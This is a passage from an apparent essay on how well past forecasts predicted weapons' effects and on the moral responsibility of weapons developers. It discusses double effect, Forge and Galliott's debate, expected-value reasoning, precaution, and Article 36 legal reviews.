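None of these studies scored forecasts of a weapon's social consequences. Kott and Perconti asked whether devices would exist. Tetlock and colleagues asked which governments would acquire the bomb, which depends on politics, but they didn't ask how it would affect those countries. The only evidence on forecasts of social consequences comes from the historical cases.

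| Weapon | Technical forecasts | Military effects | Social consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stirrup | None survives | None survives | None survives |
| Gunpowder | Wrong about how long castles could resist | Unclear; the forecast that artillery would replace other arms had no date | No clear forecast survives |
| Machine gun and rifle | Wrong that land weapons had stopped improving | Gatling wrong about smaller armies; Bloch mostly right about trenches | Engels right about falling monarchies; Bloch right about upheaval but wrong about Russia |
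| Bomber | Casualties per ton about three times too high | Wrong about a crushing attack in the first weeks | Wrong about mass panic; nobody foresaw the effect on hospitals |
| Atomic bomb | Good on the date of a Soviet bomb; poor on the uranium needed and on later bombs' power | Right about an arms race; the Franck committee wrong so far about war | Wrong about spreading out cities; Orwell wrong about the end of revolts |
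| Artificial intelligence | Right, but vaguely, that autonomous weapons were years away and not decades | Right about cheap drones, but people still steer most of them | Mostly too early to judge |

Some of the worst errors were technical, such as Frisch and Peierls's estimate that a bomb would need about a pound of uranium. One of the best forecasts was Engels's prediction that kings would fall, so accuracy does not decline steadily from technical to social consequences. Six famous weapons are too small a sample to calculate what percentage of forecasts were accurate.

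Gatling, Britain's air raid planners and Orwell all reasoned from the weapon to its effects, and all were more accurate about the weapon itself than about the changes it would bring to armies or society. Engels, who started from alliances and conscription instead of guns, avoided this problem.

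## What developers owe when they foresee harm, and when they cannot

A designer's share of the blame for the harm a weapon does depends partly on what the designer expected and partly on what a more careful person would have expected.

### From intended to unforeseeable

The engine-stopper, the invented box that stalls every motor within two kilometres, could have effects of four kinds.

| Effect | The developer's state of mind | Example |
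|---|---|---|
| Intended | Wanted it | Enemy lorries stop |
| Foreseen | Expected it without wanting it | Ambulances within range stop too |
| Foreseeable | Never thought of it, but a careful developer would have | Bandits steal sets and rob lorries |
| Unforeseeable | Could not reasonably have thought of it | A town far from the war grows rich repairing old steam engines |

Hardly anyone denies that developers are responsible for the harm they intend. For harm they don't intend, Heather Douglas (2003) borrows two ideas from law in *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists*. A reckless person knowingly creates an unreasonable risk, while a negligent person creates one without noticing it but should have noticed. When someone burns the brush off a field in a dry summer and the fire spreads, they are reckless if they knew it might spread and did not care, and negligent if the possibility never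 occurred to them.

Foreseeing a harm does not by itself make someone reckless, because some risks are worth taking. Driving too fast through a city is reckless if the driver does it for fun, but not if a passenger is bleeding to death. Similarly, a developer who knows that the engine-stopper will stall ambulances may have a good enough reason to build it, but one who never asked about ambulances cannot defend the decision that way.

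Heather Douglas would judge what a scientist should have foreseen by asking what a reasonable person in the same position would have thought of. She thinks this is easier to establish for scientists than for most people, because they work in close communities and constantly discuss what their results might lead to. Her argument is convincing for technical risks but works less well for social consequences, because a whole profession can have the same blind spot. Few of the officials who prepared Britain for air raids gave much thought to people who would lose their homes, so an official who neglected the problem would still have seemed careful compared with the others.

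Some scientists have claimed to be exempt from this responsibility. The physicist Percy Bridgman argued in 1947 that scientific freedom was essential and that artificial limits on subject matter were unthinkable. Heather Douglas replies that nobody values knowledge above everything else, because if people did, parents would hand over their children for chemical experiments. She adds that if scientists refuse to think about consequences, outsiders will have to do it for them, and scientists will lose much of the freedom Bridgman wanted to protect.

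Nobody deserves blame for an effect that no careful person could have foreseen, but the developer might still have to pay for the damage. BBVA OpenMind's *technology and the burden of responsibility* describes how civil liability has expanded as courts have come to require less proof of intention. Under strict liability, a company can owe compensation even if it took all reasonable care.

### Double effect

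According to the doctrine of double effect, a harm that would be wrong to cause on purpose can be permissible to cause as a side effect. The philosopher Suzanne Uniacke explains the doctrine in Rappert and Selgelid's essay collection *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (2013). It goes back to Thomas Aquinas, who thought private individuals must never set out to kill but could defend themselves with force they knew might be fatal.

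The doctrine of double effect sets four conditions. The act must not be wrong in itself, the person must not intend the bad effect, the bad effect must not be the means to the good one, and the good must be important enough to justify the bad. An army that stalls enemy lorries, and regrets that an ambulance stalls with them, might meet all four. If it stalls ambulances so that the enemy will surrender to save its wounded, it fails the second and third.

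A weapon's designer can't use the doctrine of double effect to excuse the weapon's ordinary use, because the designer intends the weapon to harm people. The doctrine could apply only to side effects, such as later misuse. Uniacke notes that even misuse is not a typical case, because somebody else has to choose to do it. She argues that people are answerable for another's act if they could reasonably foresee it and supplied the means or the opportunity. For example, a bartender who takes due care can still expect that some customer will one day drive home drunk, and has to take that into account.

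A designer who did not intend a harm must still show that the intended good was important enough to justify it and that there was no safer way to achieve that good. In Uniacke's view, someone who has supplied the means of doing harm has a stronger duty than a bystander to try to prevent it.

### Forge and the Kalashnikov rifle

The Australian philosopher John Forge thinks weapons designers can never meet this burden. His best-known example is Mikhail Kalashnikov, who designed the AK-47 rifle for the Soviet army just after the Second World War.

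Forge, in *No Consolation For Kalashnikov* (2007), quotes an interview that Kalashnikov gave in his old age. Kalashnikov said he did not worry when people used his guns for national liberation or defence, but became "very distressed and upset" when the guns killed peaceful people. He calmed himself by remembering that he had invented the rifle to protect his country. Forge thinks this is no excuse. His argument, which he developed over several works, has six steps:

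1. It is wrong to harm people unless doing so prevents at least as much harm.
2. It is also wrong to knowingly provide the means to harm people without the same justification.
3. Weapons research, meaning work whose aim is the design of a new or improved weapon or of what is needed to use it, produces designs. Anyone with the materials and skills can go on copying a design.
4. A design therefore outlasts the war or threat that led someone to create it.
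5. The designer cannot know who will use it later, or for what.
6. A present need therefore cannot justify weapons research.

In Galliott and Forge (2021), *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Forge accepts that Soviet factories were right to build T-34 tanks to fight the Germans. But the Soviet army later used tanks of the same design to put down an uprising in East Germany in 1953 and a revolution in Hungary in 1956. German death squads in the Soviet Union shot at least a million people with a rifle based on an 1898 design. Forge does not hold its designer, Paul Mauser, responsible for those murders, but thinks that designing the rifle was wrong.

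The last step does not quite follow from the first two, which allow a person to provide a weapon if there is good reason to think it will prevent at least as much harm as it causes. But when Forge applies them to designers, he requires good reason to believe that the weapon will have *only* justified uses, which is a much stricter test. A Soviet tank designer in 1941 might have expected some later government to misuse the T-34 and still have thought that defeating Nazi Germany would prevent far more harm than all the misuse would cause. Forge can reply that a designer who can't estimate the later harm has no right to assume that it is small.

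A developer can sometimes foresee that a weapon will be misused without foreseeing the particular misuse. Kalashnikov couldn't have foreseen that insurgents in Iraq would kill civilians with his rifle sixty years later, but he could easily have foreseen that someone would use it to kill innocent people.

Forge's position on weapons research has hardened. In 2007 he advised young scientists to do such research only when their country was under immediate threat. He suggested they keep the patents, license them until the danger had passed and then have the remaining weapons destroyed, although he admitted this was utopian. In his chapter for Rappert and Selgelid, he still allows for exceptional circumstances in theory but thinks they never arise in practice.

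### Defence against an aggressor

Forge argues that no weapon is purely defensive, in response to most people's view that a country may design weapons to defend itself. A missile shield can protect a country from retaliation after it attacks another. A bomb precise enough to hit a bridge and spare the hospital beside it would also suit someone who wants to destroy the hospital.

This is a good argument against calling a weapon harmless, but it does not show that a threatened country should do without one. Forge's earlier rule also has a timing problem. British scientists began developing radar in 1935, four years before the war and five before the Battle of Britain. If they had waited for an immediate threat, they would probably have started too late.

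Jai Galliott, who has worked on military ethics for armed forces, argues in the debate with Forge that refusing to take part also has consequences. If conscientious engineers leave, a less reputable manufacturer may take over the work. Those who stay could design an autonomous weapon that calls off a strike when it detects the Red Cross symbol, or one that does not fire at schools and hospitals. Galliott thinks that people's duty to prevent harm grows with their power to do so, and that a designer might even be wrong to refuse work the public has asked for.

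Forge replies that a designer is not accountable for harm she merely fails to prevent. This is the main disagreement between them, and few people would go as far as Forge. Uniacke notes that even supporters of double effect, who generally think it worse to do harm than to allow it, hold that it can be wrong to let an innocent person come to harm.

Galliott's argument depends more on the facts. An engineer who stays makes the weapon safer only if the army accepts the safeguard and leaves it switched on. Software that recognises hospitals to spare them could also help a commander attack them. So an engineer who uses this argument should be able to say which safeguard they expect, and when they would resign if they did not get it.

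### Would the argument forbid too much?

Galliott also objects that Forge's reasoning would rule out ordinary technology. Cars kill people and their designers can't foresee every accident, yet governments regulate cars instead of banning them.

Forge answers by distinguishing an object's primary purpose, which is what the designer made it to do, from its other purposes. A rifle's primary purpose is to kill or injure, even if soldiers sometimes put a flower in the barrel. A lorry's is to carry goods, so a terrorist who drives one into a crowd is using it for something else. Forge holds designers responsible for the primary purpose, and weapons are the only objects whose primary purpose is to kill.

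In his chapter for Rappert and Selgelid, Forge says that if research could lead to a weapon, its benefits can justify it only if they prevent harm. A firm that developed a device to stop the engines of runaway lorries could therefore cite the lives it would save. If the firm wanted the device to keep noisy motorcycles out of a park, that benefit would not help justify the research, however many people enjoyed the quiet. Much civilian computing mainly saves time or entertains people, and some of it could help an army. On a strict reading, Forge's rule would stop a great deal of research that most people consider well worth a small risk.

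### "The users are to blame"

Scientists have often said that they only discover things, and that engineers and politicians are responsible for what happens next. In *On Genies and Bottles*, Koepsell (2009) asks why the people best placed to reveal new dangers should escape blame for them.

People other than the killer can also be to blame for a death. The philosopher Seumas Miller, another contributor to Rappert and Selgelid's collection, gives the example of five men who each stab a sixth man once. He dies, although no single wound was necessary or sufficient to kill him. Each of the five is fully responsible for his death, jointly with the others.

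Miller thinks that someone else's later choice can reduce a scientist's responsibility. If the harm was unlikely, far in the future and dependent on many other people's choices, the scientist may bear no responsibility at all. Kalashnikov's responsibility for one murder in Iraq was therefore probably very small. But this reasoning does not excuse him for the misuse of his rifle in general, because such misuse was never unlikely.

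Miller also defends the principle that people should not foreseeably give others the means to do great harm, at least if those others will do it given the chance. The principle has exceptions, such as arming the police, which governments have good reason to do. A developer has the strongest defence if it chose its customers carefully and one of them unexpectedly turned out to be a criminal, but its defence is weak if it sold to anyone who could pay.

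### "Someone else would have built it"

The defence that others will make the same discovery anyway is sometimes true. Koepsell imagines a scientist who thinks of a way to double the power of a hydrogen bomb and realises that others will find it too, perhaps in five years. That delay could still matter a great deal, because governments might sign a treaty in the meantime. The rival may also be much further behind than people fear, as Germany was with the atomic bomb.

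Even when the defence is true for each developer, it can be a poor one for all of them together. In his chapter for Rappert and Selgelid, the psychologist Michael Smithson uses the example of two countries that each hold a stock of smallpox virus. Suppose each country would most like to keep its own stock while the other destroys its stock, and would least like the reverse. Both would rather see both stocks destroyed than both kept.

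| | Country B destroys its stock | Country B keeps its stock |
|---|---|---|
| **Country A destroys its stock** | Second best for both | Worst for A, best for B |
| **Country A keeps its stock** | Best for A, worst for B | Third best for both |

A is better off keeping the virus whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both keep it, although both would prefer that neither did. Each can truthfully say that the other would have kept the virus anyway.

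Miller finds the same pattern among companies competing for profit, universities competing for status and governments competing for military advantage. A company may go ahead with a dangerous experiment because it expects a less scrupulous rival to do so. Since one scientist's resignation won't solve this, the competitors need an agreement that covers all of them and some way to check that they are keeping it.

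### "Nobody could have known"

People often say they could not have known a weapon would cause harm when all they can honestly say is that they did not know. The defence should still be taken seriously, because hindsight makes old warnings look clearer than they were.

In 2001 a team of Australian scientists reported an experiment with mousepox, a virus related to smallpox. According to Miller, they wanted a treatment to make mice infertile, because Australia has mouse plagues. They added a mouse gene to the virus and created a strain that killed even vaccinated mice. The result suggested a way for terrorists to make smallpox that would defeat the human vaccine.

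The scientists did not intend to create the deadly strain or, it seems, expect to. But later that year the virologists Arno Müllbacher and Mario Lobigs argued in an article that earlier research could have predicted the result. If they were right, the strain was foreseeable. Because they wrote after the event, though, a fair judge would want to know how many specialists would have predicted the strain beforehand.

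A developer can't plead ignorance of a harm without making some effort to find out about it. *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* describes two ways to meet that obligation. The developer can work out how people are likely to use the knowledge and then decide whether to continue, or can find a way to prevent misuse without losing the benefits. A 2005 statement by a network of science academies asks scientists to consider the "reasonably foreseeable consequences" of their work, according to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*.

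### Teams and a duty of restraint

Large teams develop most modern weapons, so an engineer who designs one valve may feel that others are responsible for the weapon. Miller compares research to a battle in which a mortar squad, pilots and infantry do separate jobs but are all trying to defeat the enemy. Similarly, people who knowingly work towards the same weapon share responsibility for it, though someone who made one tiny contribution among thousands over many years may have only a minimal share.

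Galliott thinks responsibility comes in degrees, and objects that Forge does not allow for this. Forge answers that only blame does. The disagreement makes little practical difference, since both would blame the director of a weapons laboratory more than its cleaner.

Koepsell asks whether scientists have a duty of restraint, a duty not to investigate things whose only or best uses are harmful. He compares this with medical research, where scientists abused the people they studied until institutions began to stop them. Even Edward Jenner, who saved millions of lives with his smallpox vaccine, tested it by trying to infect a child. American guidelines now require researchers to respect the people they study, to aim at some benefit and to protect the vulnerable. Koepsell would extend these principles from the people in an experiment to all of humanity. He would also require scientists to study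 ethics before they could get funding.

The comparison with medical trials is limited because humanity, unlike a patient, can't agree to take part. A duty to avoid research that has *only* harmful uses, which the science academies also endorsed in 2005, would cover very few projects, because even the scientist with the bigger hydrogen bomb could say that it would deter an attack. Koepsell's wording, "only or best uses", covers more, but it requires someone to compare good uses with bad ones.

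### Adding up the expected harm

One way to compare them is to calculate an expected value. The philosopher Thomas Douglas (no relation to Heather Douglas's argument) explains the method in Rappert and Selgelid's collection with invented numbers. A scientist could discover how to make a flu virus spread through the air between people. There is a 50 percent chance that the knowledge will lead to a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives, and a 5 percent chance that terrorists will use it to kill 100,000 people. Multiplying each outcome by its probability gives:

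0.5 × 5,000 − 0.05 × 100,000 = 2,500 − 5,000 = −2,500

On average the project would lead to the loss of 2,500 lives, so the scientist should not go ahead. The break-even point is a 2.5 percent chance of an attack, since 0.025 × 100,000 is 2,500.

Thomas Douglas adds that if somebody else might make the discovery anyway, the scientist should compare going ahead with what would happen otherwise. The scientist can then put numbers on the claim that someone else would have built it. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that another team would do the same work. In the last row of the table, the other team is careless and would double the chance of an attack to 10 percent, but would give up if the scientist got there first. These numbers are also invented.

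| What would happen otherwise | Go ahead | Hold back | Effect of going ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else would do it | −2,500 | 0 | 2,500 more deaths |
| An equally careful team probably would | −2,500 | −2,000 | 500 more deaths |
| A careless team probably would, unless beaten to it | −2,500 | −6,000 | 3,500 fewer deaths |

Developers may defend building a weapon by saying that someone else would build it anyway. If the other team would do the job just as well, going ahead adds less harm but still brings no benefit. It saves lives only if the other team would be more careless, which is Galliott's argument about less reputable manufacturers. This also depends on the careless team giving up, and rivals often don't. The Soviet Union kept working on its own atomic bomb after the United States had built one.

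### When the numbers are missing

Nobody knows the chance that terrorists will use a particular discovery. If experts can say only that it lies between 1 and 10 percent, the project might on average save 1,500 lives or lose 7,500. Because that range includes the break-even point, the scientist can't use the calculation to decide what to do. Even the range may be too narrow. Smithson reports that when people give ranges they are 90 percent sure contain the right answer, fewer than half of those ranges do.

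Giving every outcome the same chance makes the answer depend on how the outcomes are listed, so the method is less neutral than it may seem. Suppose the engine-stopper's developer lists two outcomes, misuse and no misuse. Misuse gets a 50 percent chance. If the developer divides misuse into theft by bandits, use by rebels and use by a dictator, the list has four outcomes and the chance of misuse rises to 75 percent, even though only the list has changed.

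Outcomes that nobody lists are an even bigger problem, because leaving one out has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. In 1937, a British official calculating the expected value of preparing for air raids would have included beds and coffins but not the National Health Service. Adding a line for "anything else" helps only a little. In experiments where people judged why a car won't start, they gave too little weight to causes lumped together under such a heading.

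Smithson's ideas suggest giving one group of experts a short list of possible outcomes and another group a long one, then treating their answers as low and high estimates. This would at least show how much the experts' answers depend on the list, though it can't identify an outcome that neither group thought of.

Thomas Douglas accepts many of these difficulties. He would treat expected values as an imperfect guide and depart from them for good reasons, such as avoiding a small chance of catastrophe. That seems sensible. In the flu example, the calculation is most useful for showing that anyone who wants to go ahead must believe the chance of an attack is below 2.5 percent, and critics can then ask for evidence of that.

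### Precaution

When the numbers are missing, many people would choose caution. The philosopher Steve Clarke, also in Rappert and Selgelid's collection, points out that the "precautionary principle" can mean at least three things. The mildest version says that decision-makers must not ignore a serious danger just because scientists are not certain of it. A stricter version requires whoever proposes an activity to prove that it is safe. The strictest forbids an activity, whatever its benefits, if there is even a small doubt about its safety and the worst outcome is bad enough.

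Clarke shows that the strictest version can forbid every option at once. It would rule out nuclear power because of accidents, coal because of climate change, and using less energy because of possible unrest. A threatened country faces the same problem with the engine-stopper, since building it may arm a future dictator and not building it may lose a war. Forge avoids this problem because he does not count failing to prevent harm as wrong, which makes refusing to build always permissible. Someone who thinks a designer who refused would share the blame for a lost war cannot use this solution.

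Milder versions of precaution are more useful. *The Idea of Precaution* notes that researchers are often the first, and sometimes the only, people who can recognise the damage their work might do. They can warn the authorities long before anyone has proof. But this kind of precaution has a limited effect on the Collingridge dilemma, because a warning about an unknown social consequence can't be very specific.

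### Reversible steps and continued monitoring

Collingridge's answer was to make decisions that people could easily undo. Smithson uses invented examples to show the value of having an option between banning research and leaving it alone.

| Policy | Result without misuse | Result with misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Allow freely | 1 | 0 |
| Regulate | 0.99 | 0.1 |
| Ban | 0.69 | 0.69 |

With these values, the best policy is to allow the research freely if the chance of misuse is below about 9 percent, regulate it between 9 and 33 percent, and ban it above that. If regulation were not available, the best policy would be to allow the research freely until the chance reached 31 percent. So a government that considers only a ban or complete freedom may take much larger risks than it needs to.

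Small steps are also easier to reverse because fewer people come to depend on them. *Editors' Overview*, which introduces a collection of articles on treating new technologies as social experiments, describes how the European Union promoted biofuels as a green technology. When doubts arose, the policy was hard to change because several member states had come to depend on the industry financially.

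For weapons, the most important step to delay is the release of the design, because nobody can recall a blueprint once other countries have copied it. An army can still recall a hundred engine-stoppers from a trial, so the developer could first lend a few sets to one unit, keep the key component secret and agree on a date to review the results. However, a secret trial gives outsiders little chance to notice problems, and a country at war may be unwilling to wait.

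Continued monitoring costs less than a ban and can reveal effects that nobody predicted. The developer could track thefts, resales and copies, and ask police and local officials how people were using the sets. Monitoring works badly for weapons that armies keep in storage. It achieves nothing unless someone has the power to act on the findings, so the developer and the buyer should agree in advance what would make them stop deliveries.

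Monitoring also changes what the developer is responsible for. Bandits' use of the engine-stopper might surprise the developer the first time. After the third report, the developer now foresees it, and would be reckless to keep selling sets in the same way without a very good reason.

### What a legal review asks

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires member states to review new weapons before using them. A state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the treaty but reviews new weapons under its own policy.

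The lawyers who carry out these reviews ask, for example, whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering, whether soldiers can aim it at a military target and whether it would do severe, lasting damage to the environment. They consider how an army would normally use the weapon, not every way someone might misuse it. Each government reviews its own weapons and does not have to publish the results.

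Lawyers reviewing the engine-stopper might ask whether it would shut down a hospital's generator, but they would not have to ask whether it would help a province break away or lead a government to give conscripts the vote, because international law does not forbid a weapon for changing who holds power. Galliott suggests strengthening Article 36 to make governments supervise manufacturers more closely, but even a much stricter test of lawfulness would not cover such political effects. Kalashnikov's rifle would probably pass, since a soldier can aim it at a single enemy and it wounds people much as other military rifles do.
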